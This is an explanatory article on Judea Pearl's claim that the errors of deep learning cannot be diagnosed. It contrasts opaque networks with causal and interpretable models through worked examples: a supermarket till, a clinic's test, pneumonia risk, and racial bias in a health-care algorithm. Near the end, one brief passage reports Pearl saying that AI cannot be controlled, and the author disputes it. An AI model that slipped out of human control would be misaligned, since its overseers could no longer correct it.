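# Can we trust AI systems whose errors we cannot diagnose?

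## What did Judea Pearl say about the failures of deep learning?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, from face recognition on phones to chatbots. It produces neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights automatically by working through examples. Nobody writes down the rules the program ends up following, and its makers can record every step of a calculation without understanding why those steps produce the result. This is usually called opacity. It bothers few people while the results are good, but when a system misreads a scan or turns down a sound loan application, those who depend on it want to know what caused the error and whether it will happen again.

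Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that deep learning repairs and optimises itself and is mostly right, but that when it is wrong, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong and what should be fixed." The remark comes from "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines", his essay for John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019). Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award, the highest distinction in computing, for work on probability and causation, and does not work on deep learning himself.

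### How training makes a network opaque

A supermarket's self-checkout till could use a deep network to identify products. A camera photographs whatever the customer puts on the scale, and the network receives the photograph as a long list of numbers, a few for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. The units in the next layer do the same with the numbers they receive, and so on through many layers. The network is called "deep" because it has many layers. The last layer produces one score per product, and the till charges for the product with the highest score.

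Before training, the weights and charges are random. The computer takes a photograph with a known label, measures how far the network's scores are from the right ones, and works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process with the next photograph. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η sets the size of the step. David Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens connections after right answers and weakens them after wrong ones, billions of times over.

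A toy version with two weights shows what information the routine uses. The score for "orange" is w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the fruit has orange peel and x₂ is 1 if it lies in a red net. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, so a photograph of an orange in a net scores 0.3. The right score is 1, which makes the squared error 0.7² = 0.49. The slope of this error is −1.4 for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.14, to 0.34 and 0.24. The same photograph then scores 0.58, with a squared error of about 0.18.

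That is real progress, made without any engineer's involvement. But the weight on the net has risen exactly as much as the weight on the peel, because both were in the picture when the answer was "orange" and nothing in the calculation concerns which of the two makes a fruit an orange. Only photographs that show one without the other, of loose oranges or of grapefruit in red nets, would make the two weights differ.

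The problem is easy to see in the toy example because the weight of 0.24 is next to the word "net". A working network has millions or billions of weights with no words next to them. Its inputs are brightness values, and whatever represents "red net" inside it may involve thousands of weights that are also part of other calculations. Anyone can read a weight of 0.0173 between two units, but the number explains nothing by itself. Bau calls this an embarrassment of data. He told Mounk that neuroscientists may need five years to study a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a few minutes. The hard part is finding out what information those signals carry and which of it the network uses for its answer.

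Pearl calls deep learning curve fitting. He told Martin Ford, in the 2018 interview collection *Architects of Intelligence*, that he meant this as a description, not an insult. He explained that training fits a function to a cloud of points, and that the function is so intricate, with thousands of hills and valleys, that nobody can predict its shape beforehand.

### Three places where the fault may lie

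In his 2019 essay in Brockman's collection, Pearl argues that training corrects itself as it goes, so the makers never need to understand any particular correction. The results are mostly right, so users have little reason to press for an explanation, and Pearl reports meeting many who are content to say that the system works and they don't know why. When an error turns up, the engineers have no design to go back to, because nobody designed the part that failed. Pearl writes that they do not know whether the fault is in the program, in the method, or in an environment that has changed.

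On a natural reading, "program" means the ordinary software that runs the network and feeds it data, "method" means learning from examples, including whatever the network learns by accident, and "environment" means the part of the world that supplies the inputs. Suppose someone notices on Monday that the till is charging for grapefruit when customers buy oranges. Perhaps an update to the camera software has dimmed the reds, so that oranges look yellow in the images sent to the network. Perhaps training gave so much weight to red nets that loose oranges have never scored well. Or perhaps the grower has sent a paler variety that wasn't in the training photographs.

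All three causes produce the same receipt, showing one grapefruit, but they need different remedies. The shop should undo the update in the first case, train with different photographs in the second, and add pictures of the new variety in the third. A wrong guess about the cause can also do harm. If the engineers retrain the network on the dimmed pictures, the errors will stop but the software fault will remain, and the errors will return when somebody corrects the reds.

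Pearl complains that people who use deep learning give up the ability to find an error, correct it, and know that the correction has changed nothing else. He says they accept this loss because they so rarely need the ability. A till that looks up barcodes in a price list does allow this kind of repair. If it charges the wrong price for an item, a technician can find the entry and correct it, knowing that no other price has changed.

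### What a diagnosis would have to contain

"What went wrong" can mean any of five questions, and it helps to take them one at a time. Here are the answers for the till, supposing that the red nets were to blame.

1. Detection: was the output wrong? A customer reads her receipt and complains. The network's scores could not have revealed the error, since the highest of them was for grapefruit. Somebody had to look at the fruit.
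2. Pattern: which inputs fail? The staff compare a week of receipts with the recordings from the tills. Every orange that went wrong was loose, and every orange in a net went through correctly.
3. Mechanism: what happened inside? Engineers erase the net from a photograph that used to work and watch the score for "orange" collapse. They then find a group of units that respond to red mesh and supply most of that score.
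4. Origin: what in the data, the training or the setting produced this? The training photographs came from a depot that packs nearly all its oranges in red nets. The supermarket sold them in nets too, until that Monday.
5. Repair: what removes it? The engineers add photographs of loose oranges and of other fruit in red nets, and train again. They then test the network on new photographs of the whole range, because retraining has shifted weights everywhere and may have spoiled something that used to work.

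Diagnosis means knowing the cause of a failure well enough to say where it will recur and what change would remove it. Once the staff know the pattern, they have part of this. They can predict that loose oranges will fail, and a clerk can key those in by hand. But no customer has yet put a grapefruit in a red net on the scale, so without the discovery about the mesh, the staff could not predict that it would be mistaken for an orange.

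The example also shows that the sources of error Pearl lists can overlap. In training, the network learned to treat the netting as a sign of oranges, and a change in the shop exposed this. The receipts would have been right if either the training or the shop had been different, so the error can't be assigned to the method or the environment alone. A technician might also fix the fault without understanding it. Retraining the network on more photographs of everything might work by luck, but the technician could not tell whether the fault was gone or only rarer.

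Pearl's sentence bears mainly on the last three questions. "What went wrong" concerns the mechanism and origin of an error, and "what should be fixed" concerns its repair. Wherever somebody can check the outputs against the truth, they can count an opaque system's wrong receipts and sort them by type of fruit, so it is too strong to speak of not having a clue. The claim is most plausible for mechanism and origin, so a refutation would have to address those.

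### What Pearl compared it with, and what he concedes

Pearl compared deep learning with Bayesian networks, which he helped to invent in the 1980s. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability table for each variable. Despite the name, it is not a neural network. A computer can use it to reason back from symptoms to a disease. The builders of these systems modelled the disease instead of imitating the physician. As a result, he told Ford, users understood why the system gave a particular result and how to modify it when the environment changed. In the essay, he complains that this ability to modify the system has been lost.

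He also told Ford about an old quarrel in the field. The "scruffies" wanted to build something that worked and did not care whether it obeyed any theory, while the "neaties" wanted to know why it worked and to have guarantees. Pearl sided with the neaties, who were a minority, and he thought in 2018 that the scruffies still dominated the field because funders and industry like quick success. Readers may discount his complaint a little because his own methods had lost ground, but they can still assess his argument about repair without taking sides.

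Pearl treats the ability to repair something as an important part of understanding it. He told the Daily Bruin (2020) that people understand television in the sense that they can find the right channel with the knob and can also repair the station when something breaks. By that standard, a company that can run and retrain a network but cannot say what broke understands only how to operate it.

Pearl still sees value in opaque systems. In the 2019 essay he grants that they can do marvellous work, citing the human brain as proof, and accepts that deep learning has a place in the makeup of intelligence. He attributes his own refusal to spend time on it partly to taste. He also accepts, up to a point, the argument that people get along well with human helpers whose brains they do not understand, though he thinks it depends on how alike human brains are. He told Ford that the field's concentration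 on deep learning was a "hang-up" and its triumphs low-hanging fruit, but admitted that nobody had realised how much low-hanging fruit there was. He also said that neural networks would be essential components of future systems, inside causal models, which are diagrams with equations that record which variables directly influence which.

In an undated interview, causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, Pearl is more specific about the division of labour between causal analysis and neural networks. Once a causal analysis has reduced a question to a definite mathematical function, a network can approximate that function from data, and "we know exactly how to use it". His objection, then, is to using a network as the entire system, without a model that defines what its output means.

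### Language models and the claim about causes

Pearl also made a claim about deep learning's abilities, which is better known than his complaint about its failures. He has since publicly revised the claim about abilities, so it is important not to confuse the two.

The second claim rests on what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, which ranks questions on three levels. The first level covers observations, such as what sales went with what price in past records. The second covers actions, such as what will happen to sales if the shop raises the price today. The third covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that is now gone would have gone without the aspirin. Philosophers call these last questions counterfactuals. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl presented the ability to ask them as the cornerstone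 of scientific thought. In his view, deep learning worked on the first level, and no amount of data could move it to a higher one.

Pearl's point was mathematical. He told Ford that even with infinite data, one cannot tell whether A causes B or B causes A. Suppose two lamps, A and B, are always either both on or both off, each state half the time. In one house A's switch also controls B, and in another B's switch also controls A. However long the lamps are recorded, the records look the same in both houses. The probability that B is on, given that A is on, is 1. Now suppose somebody overrides the wiring and turns A on by hand, which Pearl writes as do(A = on). B is then on with probability 1 in the first house and ½ in the second. A learner that has only the records cannot work out which probability is right for a given house.

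After ChatGPT appeared, Pearl said he had had to reconsider his proof. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview by his co-author Dana Mackenzie published that September in the American Statistical Association's magazine, he said he had not taken into account that the training data might itself contain causal information, as text does. People write about the results of experiments and about what would have happened under different circumstances. A program trained on their writing can repeat the answers without having seen any of the underlying events. Pearl concluded that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold for such systems. The mathematics about the lamps is still sound, but it assumed that a learning machine has only records of lamps to learn from, and that assumption no longer holds.

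Pearl had also tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, which he wrote with Mackenzie. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would be alive if the first rifleman had not fired. He would not, because the second rifleman had the same signal and also fired. ChatGPT first responded with remarks about the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+. The answer included the term "overdetermination", which describes an effect that has more than one sufficient cause.

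Pearl still told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that anyone who reframed the same puzzle in terms of inoculations would have to start prompting from scratch. His only evidence was his own conversations with the chatbot in 2023, and models have improved so much since then that his remark is no guide to what they can do now. He rated systems that learn by trial and error, such as chess programs, higher than before, at "level one and three-fourths". They learn from their own actions, but in his view they cannot work out the effect of a move they have never tried, or of two moves together.

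In 2024, Pearl told Aleksander Molak in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence* that language models are trained on text by people who have causal models of the world, and that the programs copy those models and mix them into a salad of associations. "How the salad works, I don't know," he said. He called it a new black box, a "salad of rumors", that one has to experiment with from the outside.

Pearl softened his position on whether a network can answer causal questions, but he did not revise his 2019 complaint about the difficulty of finding out why it answered as it did. Whether a system can answer causal questions is independent of whether anyone can diagnose its errors. A formula that predicts house prices from floor area and postcode contains no information about causes, yet anyone can trace its errors by hand. A language model might answer all but one of the questions on Pearl's ladder of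 causation correctly for a year, and its makers might still be unable to find out why it got that one wrong. If Pearl's picture is right, language models even add a possible source of error, because the model may have copied a mistaken passage written by a person.

Pearl's way of testing language models illustrates the same point, though he did not say so. When Molak brought up the large causal benchmarks that researchers now use, Pearl said he did not love them. He prefers the firing squad example, which has four variables, because he knows what the answer should be and can see under which conditions the program finds it. In terms of the five questions, this is detection and some work on the pattern. He could vary the prompt until the program answered correctly, but he learned nothing about the mechanism. He could detect errors only because he already knew the answer, and in a big problem,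 he said, "we don't know the answer". Molak also mentioned a benchmark by Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and others that generates such stories with known answers. Language models did much worse on it when the stories named bare variables instead of familiar objects, which is another pattern in the failures without an explanation of their cause.

Pearl told causaLens, "Let's not talk about LLMs because we don't know what they are." Yet he uses them himself, and told Molak that they improve the text of his papers and suggest metaphors or more poetic phrases. He cannot diagnose their errors, but in this work he can judge every suggestion before it does any harm.

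Pearl's later statements are mostly about broader questions about AI. In 2023 he told Mackenzie that he had once felt safe about AI and used to compare it to raising teenagers, where education usually works but the world occasionally gets a tyrant. He no longer felt safe with machines vastly faster than people, and he did not know how to begin talking about controlling them. In January 2026 he discussed with Sam Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, why language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. At a conference that September, he said that anyone who claims to be able to control AI "is talking nonsense", according to the Pepperdine Graphic. The only case he knew of a lesser mind commanding a greater one was a baby and its mother.

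Pearl's remark about control goes well beyond his 2019 argument, and he offered much less support for it. People who cannot say why a till mistook an orange can still switch the till off. On the narrower matter of mistakes and how to repair them, Pearl still looks to causal models. The publisher of the revised edition of Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2026), which came out in October, presents these models as a blueprint for an AI that can learn from its mistakes and take responsibility for them.

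## How would a causal model make a failure traceable?

Pearl proposes building a system from separate parts, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. When a result is wrong, the user can examine the parts one at a time and replace only the one that no longer fits the world. Pearl calls this modularity. He told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that his Bayesian networks had it before he knew where it came from. He later concluded that it comes from causality and that builders lose it if they lose causality.

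### A medical test that goes wrong

A clinic tests its patients for a disease that 1% of them have. The test detects 90% of the cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of the healthy patients. A causal model of this has two variables, the disease and the test result, and one arrow from the disease to the result because the disease affects the result. The three percentages complete the model. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy, and 90 of the ill patients and 495 of the healthy ones test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 90 in 585 chance, or 15.4%, of being ill.

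Later, the doctors notice that only 4.3% of the patients with a positive result are ill. If the clinic had used a program that learned the 15.4% figure directly from old records, the staff could retrain it and get 4.3%, but they would learn nothing about the cause. With the causal model, they can work out how far each of the three percentages would have to change, with the other two held fixed, to produce the new figure.

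| Per 10,000 patients (rounded) | Original model | False alarms rise to 20% | Prevalence falls to 0.25% | Detection falls to 22.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Patients who test positive | 585 | 2,070 | 521 | 518 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 15.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Ill patients who test negative | 10 | 10 | 3 | 78 |

The clinic can narrow down the cause using a figure it already has, the share of all patients who test positive. If false alarms have risen, that share is now about 21%, and the staff should check the test kits. If the disease has become rarer or the test has started to miss most cases, it is about 5%. To tell those two explanations apart, the clinic would have to re-examine some of the patients who tested negative. About 1 in 120 of them would be ill if the test misses most cases, and about 1 in 3,800 if the disease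 has become rarer.

The answer also matters outside the clinic. Suppose a town where 5% of people have the disease starts using the test. A positive result there means a 19% chance of disease if the false alarm rate has risen to 20%, but a 49% chance if that rate is still 5% and the clinic's patients have become healthier instead. A program trained to output 4.3% would be wrong in both cases.

The direction of the arrow makes this possible. The clinic could summarise the same records backwards, using the share of patients who test positive (5.85%), the share of positive patients who are ill (15.4%) and the share of negative patients who are ill (0.11%). As long as nothing changes, this summary gives the same answers as the causal one. But if the false alarm rate rises to 20%, all three of its numbers change, to 20.7%, 4.3% and 0.13%, while in the causal summary only the false alarm rate changes.

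### Why the records are not enough

Pearl's three levels (seeing, intervening and imagining) matter here because a record of what happened usually fits several explanations. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, describe an invented pricing program called Charlie. A drugstore's records show that toothpaste sales did not change when the price did, so Charlie recommends a higher price. Within a month, sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies have dropped. Toothpaste sales had held steady before because the previous manager changed prices only when competitors did.

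The records accurately described what people had seen. Charlie's mistake was to use them to predict an intervention, in which the store raises its price and its competitors do not. More records from the same manager would not have helped, because they would never have contained such a case. Asking what went wrong is a third-level question, because the store has to imagine whether sales would have held up if the competitors had raised their prices too. A diagram with an arrow from the competitors' prices to the store's sales gives the answer, and adding that variable fixes the mistake.

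Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes the general claim that associations cannot identify which mechanism a change has affected. The clinic managed with records alone, but only because the staff knew from the diagram which numbers could move independently. A wrong diagram would have led to a wrong repair. Pearl gave Ford the example of malaria. People who believed that bad air caused it would take a breathing mask to the swamp when they needed a mosquito net.

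### Larger systems

Real systems have far more variables than a disease and a test, and several parts can change at once. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon generalized the clinic's method in *Why did the distribution change?* (2021). They write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ), where PAⱼ are the direct causes of Xⱼ and each factor is one mechanism. The analyst estimates every mechanism from old data and again from new data, then replaces the old versions with the new ones and sees how the result changes.

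The order of the swaps can distort the answer. Suppose that false alarms at the clinic have risen to 20% and prevalence has fallen to 0.25%, so that only 1.1% of people who test positive are ill. Whichever change the analyst enters first seems to account for about 11 of the 14 lost percentage points, and the other for only 3. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore average each change's contribution over all possible orders. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is about 7 points for each change. The number of combinations doubles with every added variable, so large systems need approximations. The method also needs a causal diagram to start with, and it assumes that the diagram's arrows have not changed.

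*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such diagrams for learning systems that companies already run. Its example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them offers. Monitoring software raises an alarm when the data shift, but the alarm doesn't show the cause, which might be a failed overnight job, a new version of the model or a real change in customer behavior. The map connects all of these, and engineers follow it from the alarm to the responsible team, then to a component, then if necessary to the outside world. If no known cause explains the shift, the result is "cannot determine". So far this is a proposal with worked scenarios and a research agenda. The map shows the learned model as a single box, without what happens inside it.

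### Models that people can read

A model can be easy to inspect without being causal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project that trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of patient features. The score is the chance that a program assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The team still chose logistic regression.

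The reason was that another program, trained on the same kind of records, had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the pattern to keep asthmatics out of hospital would have put them in danger.

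The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the team knew how to correct it, for instance by removing asthma from the data. But they did not know which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, so the networks would recommend sending them home. In the logistic regression, anyone could read the weight on asthma and change it.

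Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients. It adds up a separate risk score for each of 46 features, such as age or heart rate, plus scores for ten pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is death, g converts a probability into a scale on which scores can be added, and each f is a curve or a coloured chart a doctor can look at. The asthma term again lowered the risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that the old network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not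 found them. So the team's fear in the 1990s was probably justified. The readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods, and the old networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02.

Still, the asthma curve showed only that the model assigned asthmatics a lower risk. People had to supply the reason from their causal knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics. The repair was also partly a guess, because redrawing the curve correctly would require knowing how many of these asthmatics would have died without intensive care. That is a counterfactual question, on Pearl's third level, which doctors could not work out from the records.

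In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, generalizes from this kind of experience and recommends using a readable model from the start. She objects to the common practice of using an opaque model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, or nobody would need the first. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and no one knows which ones. Anyone looking for a fault then has two models to troubleshoot. Rudin also suggests a legal rule against opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

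Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data that come as tables of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain an error, and the defendant can hardly find out whether it changed the score.

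This comparison is weak evidence about deep learning. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if published. Her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. The algorithms her team tried there differed in performance by at most 1%, while reading the results allowed the team to correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more. She wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. However, her examples come mostly from tabular data, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where a readable model is much harder to define.

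### Language models designed to be readable

Researchers have also tried to extend the idea to language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys these attempts and groups them by five design principles. Two of these, tying a model's inner parts to human concepts and keeping most of its parts inactive, have produced results that allow some estimate of the trade-offs.

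In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, a model they built with 8 billion weights. They used software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with some 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to predict the concepts along with the text. Just before the output, an extra layer splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and a remainder. The score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. An engineer who sees a bad output can look up which concepts raised its score (mechanism), retrieve similar passages from the training data (origin), and turn a concept down without retraining (repair).

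The answers are partial, though. Suppose a word gets a score of 6, of which 3 comes from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The company's measure of how much the concepts explain includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it comes to 92%, although named concepts contribute only half the score. The layers that determine which concepts are active are also still an ordinary network. If the model wrongly activates "medical advice" on a recipe, the engineer can see the activation, but the concept layer does not show how the earlier layers produced it.

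Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison combines the effect of making the model readable with the effect of training it with less computation. To separate the two, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, while the match between concepts and their labels improved.

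The other approach constrains more of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has few connections. They then looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do a simple task. These sets were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a comparable training result, and removing them badly damaged performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, unlike those in ordinary models. But according to a comment in the forum discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, useful sparsity takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same result. Steerling's concept layer adds little computation,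 partly because it constrains only the last step.

### Can the labels be trusted?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, denies that causal models have an advantage here. His *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses a diagram of the kind Pearl uses, in which the season affects rain and sprinklers, and both make the pavement wet. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings changes none of the calculations, even though the labels make the diagram look easy to understand. Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means establishing what each internal part corresponds to in the world. Writing "tree" beside a variable does not establish that it tracks trees, any more than finding a promising unit in a neural network does. He adds that one could call it lucky that deep learning is winning, because its opacity is at least obvious, whereas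 a neat label gives people the impression that they understand.

The clinic example shows how a fault outside the model can mislead the staff. The clinic records a patient as ill when a follow-up examination confirms the disease. Suppose the disease and the test are unchanged, but the follow-up has begun to miss about seven in ten of the ill patients. The share of positives recorded as ill falls from 15.4% to about 4.3%, while the share of patients who test positive stays at 5.9%. The staff expected the first figure to be either 21% or about 5%, so they conclude that the disease has become rarer. If it had, 5.2% of patients would test positive, but the staff would need records of roughly ten thousand patients to tell that from 5.9% with any confidence. Even then, they would not find the fault in any of the model's three numbers, because it lies in the follow-up examination that determines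 who is recorded as ill.

Pearl says one benefit of causal models is that data can show which assumption needs repair by contradicting it. But he acknowledges part of the problem in *Theoretical Impediments*, where he gives a diagram of three variables, with an arrow between every pair, that no ordinary data could contradict. The result then depends entirely on the assumptions.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but found the title too strong, because size matters. If one method needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and another needs 5,000, the smaller model is easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is easy to interpret. The reviewer suggested a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". The reviewer seems right, and the point about size explains why the clinic's model is useful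 despite its faulty label. The model has only three numbers and two variables, so someone can check what each one stands for.

Other commenters pointed out that people who build a causal model choose the variables and decide how to measure them, so a wrong label is a human error that somebody can find and correct. The clinic could add a variable for "confirmed at follow-up", with an arrow from the disease. Leest and colleagues likewise make it a rule in their maps to separate what customers do from what the database records about them. One commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a bad detector, but anyone who reads the program can predict that it will fail in winter. Wentworth answered that he would not call it interpretable, since green pixels are not trees. That may be fair as a point about the word's meaning, but somebody tracing a failure mainly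 needs to be able to predict it from the program.

The harder problem is that a small enough model may not exist for the task. No known causal model performs well at recognising objects in ordinary photographs or understanding language. Pearl himself told Ford that causal reasoning solves neither problem. Even with tabular data, a model that uses only known causes of the outcome may be less accurate. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites earlier work that found this loss of accuracy on real datasets. A likely reason is that useful clues are often effects of the outcome, as a positive test is an effect of the disease. A full causal model can include such clues, as the clinic's includes the test, but then somebody has to work out how they arise.

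In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) argues for combining networks with causal models, as he does in his interviews. At the supermarket till, a network would still recognise the fruit, and a causal diagram would connect the network's input to the camera software, the grower and the way the depot packs oranges. When the network began to label loose oranges as grapefruit, staff could use the diagram to trace the errors to the change in packing. They would still have to examine the network itself to discover that it had been relying on the red nets.

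## Is bias in a black box easier to fix than other failures?

People can sometimes find and remove a fault in an opaque system, or black box, without looking inside. The best-known case is a racial bias in American health care. Bias here means a systematic error that affects one group more than others. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such programs to roughly 200 million people a year.

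### A program that predicted costs instead of illness

The program computes each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. Race is not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra help. Doctors decided whether to enrol the other patients in the top 45%.

The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared the number of chronic illnesses in Black and White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same gap, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

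The researchers could measure the gap using only the scores and the medical records, but to explain it they also needed to know what the program had learned to predict, which developers often keep secret. It predicted medical costs, and Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients' costs in the following year were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so scores that predicted costs accurately underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to get, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also contributed to the difference in costs.

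The researchers then trained three programs of their own, which differed only in what they predicted. In the program that predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% in the program that predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% in the one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target had only a small downside. Patients in the top 3% of the chronic-conditions program accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost program, but for more of the chronic illness (14.8% compared with 10.5%).

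The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training procedure but changed its prediction target to a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The doctors who reviewed the scores had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each score level would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

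### Easier to fix than people

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the study, compares it in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) with an experiment on employers that he and Marianne Bertrand had published 15 years earlier. They answered job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers had to fax the applications, set up telephone numbers and wait for months. The average did not show which firms discriminated, and nobody knew a reliable way to change the recruiters' minds.

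With the health program, the researchers could in effect test what it would do with a given patient, and repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times. They also had a prototype of the repair within months. "Humans are inscrutable in a way that algorithms are not," Mullainathan writes. He is concerned with how a program behaves when someone varies the input and holds everything else fixed, which an investigator can study even in a program whose weights no one can interpret. Pearl wrote what sounds like the opposite in the same year, but he is concerned with the steps inside a network.

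*Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) adds that people who build a program have to specify far more than a human decision-maker usually does, which gives investigators more to examine. They can examine the health program's target, for example, whereas a recruiter has no written target.

Mullainathan says his argument holds only if developers store the training data and other inputs, and a well-funded regulator has trained auditors to examine them. In 2019 he thought the United States had no such arrangement. His study supports the condition, because outsiders without the target could have documented the gap but would have had to guess at its cause. He also compares biased programs with biased people, so his argument doesn't address whether bias is easier to fix than a program's other failures.

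### Why totals help

Suppose a hospital's program makes errors on 10% of 1,000 patients in one group and on 15% of 1,000 in another. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. The hospital can be confident that something is wrong without explaining any of the 250 errors. After an attempted repair, it can count the errors again to see whether the gap has closed.

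Suppose the supermarket till charges one customer for a coconut when she buys a loaf of bread. The staff have one receipt and don't know what to compare it with. They could look for a pattern in all the past year's errors, but if the tills record 20 yes-or-no facts about each sale, there are more than a million possible combinations, and most would contain no errors. When checking for bias by race or sex, we already know from history and the law which groups to compare.

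Even then, the investigator has to compare the right things. The health program treated both groups alike when judged by costs, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with records of illness. They could find the origin easily because it was a decision someone had made before training began. They did not need to know how the program worked, since any program that predicted costs well from these data would have had much the same bias. This approach does not work when the cause is something the network learned on its own.

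### Shortcuts, known and unknown

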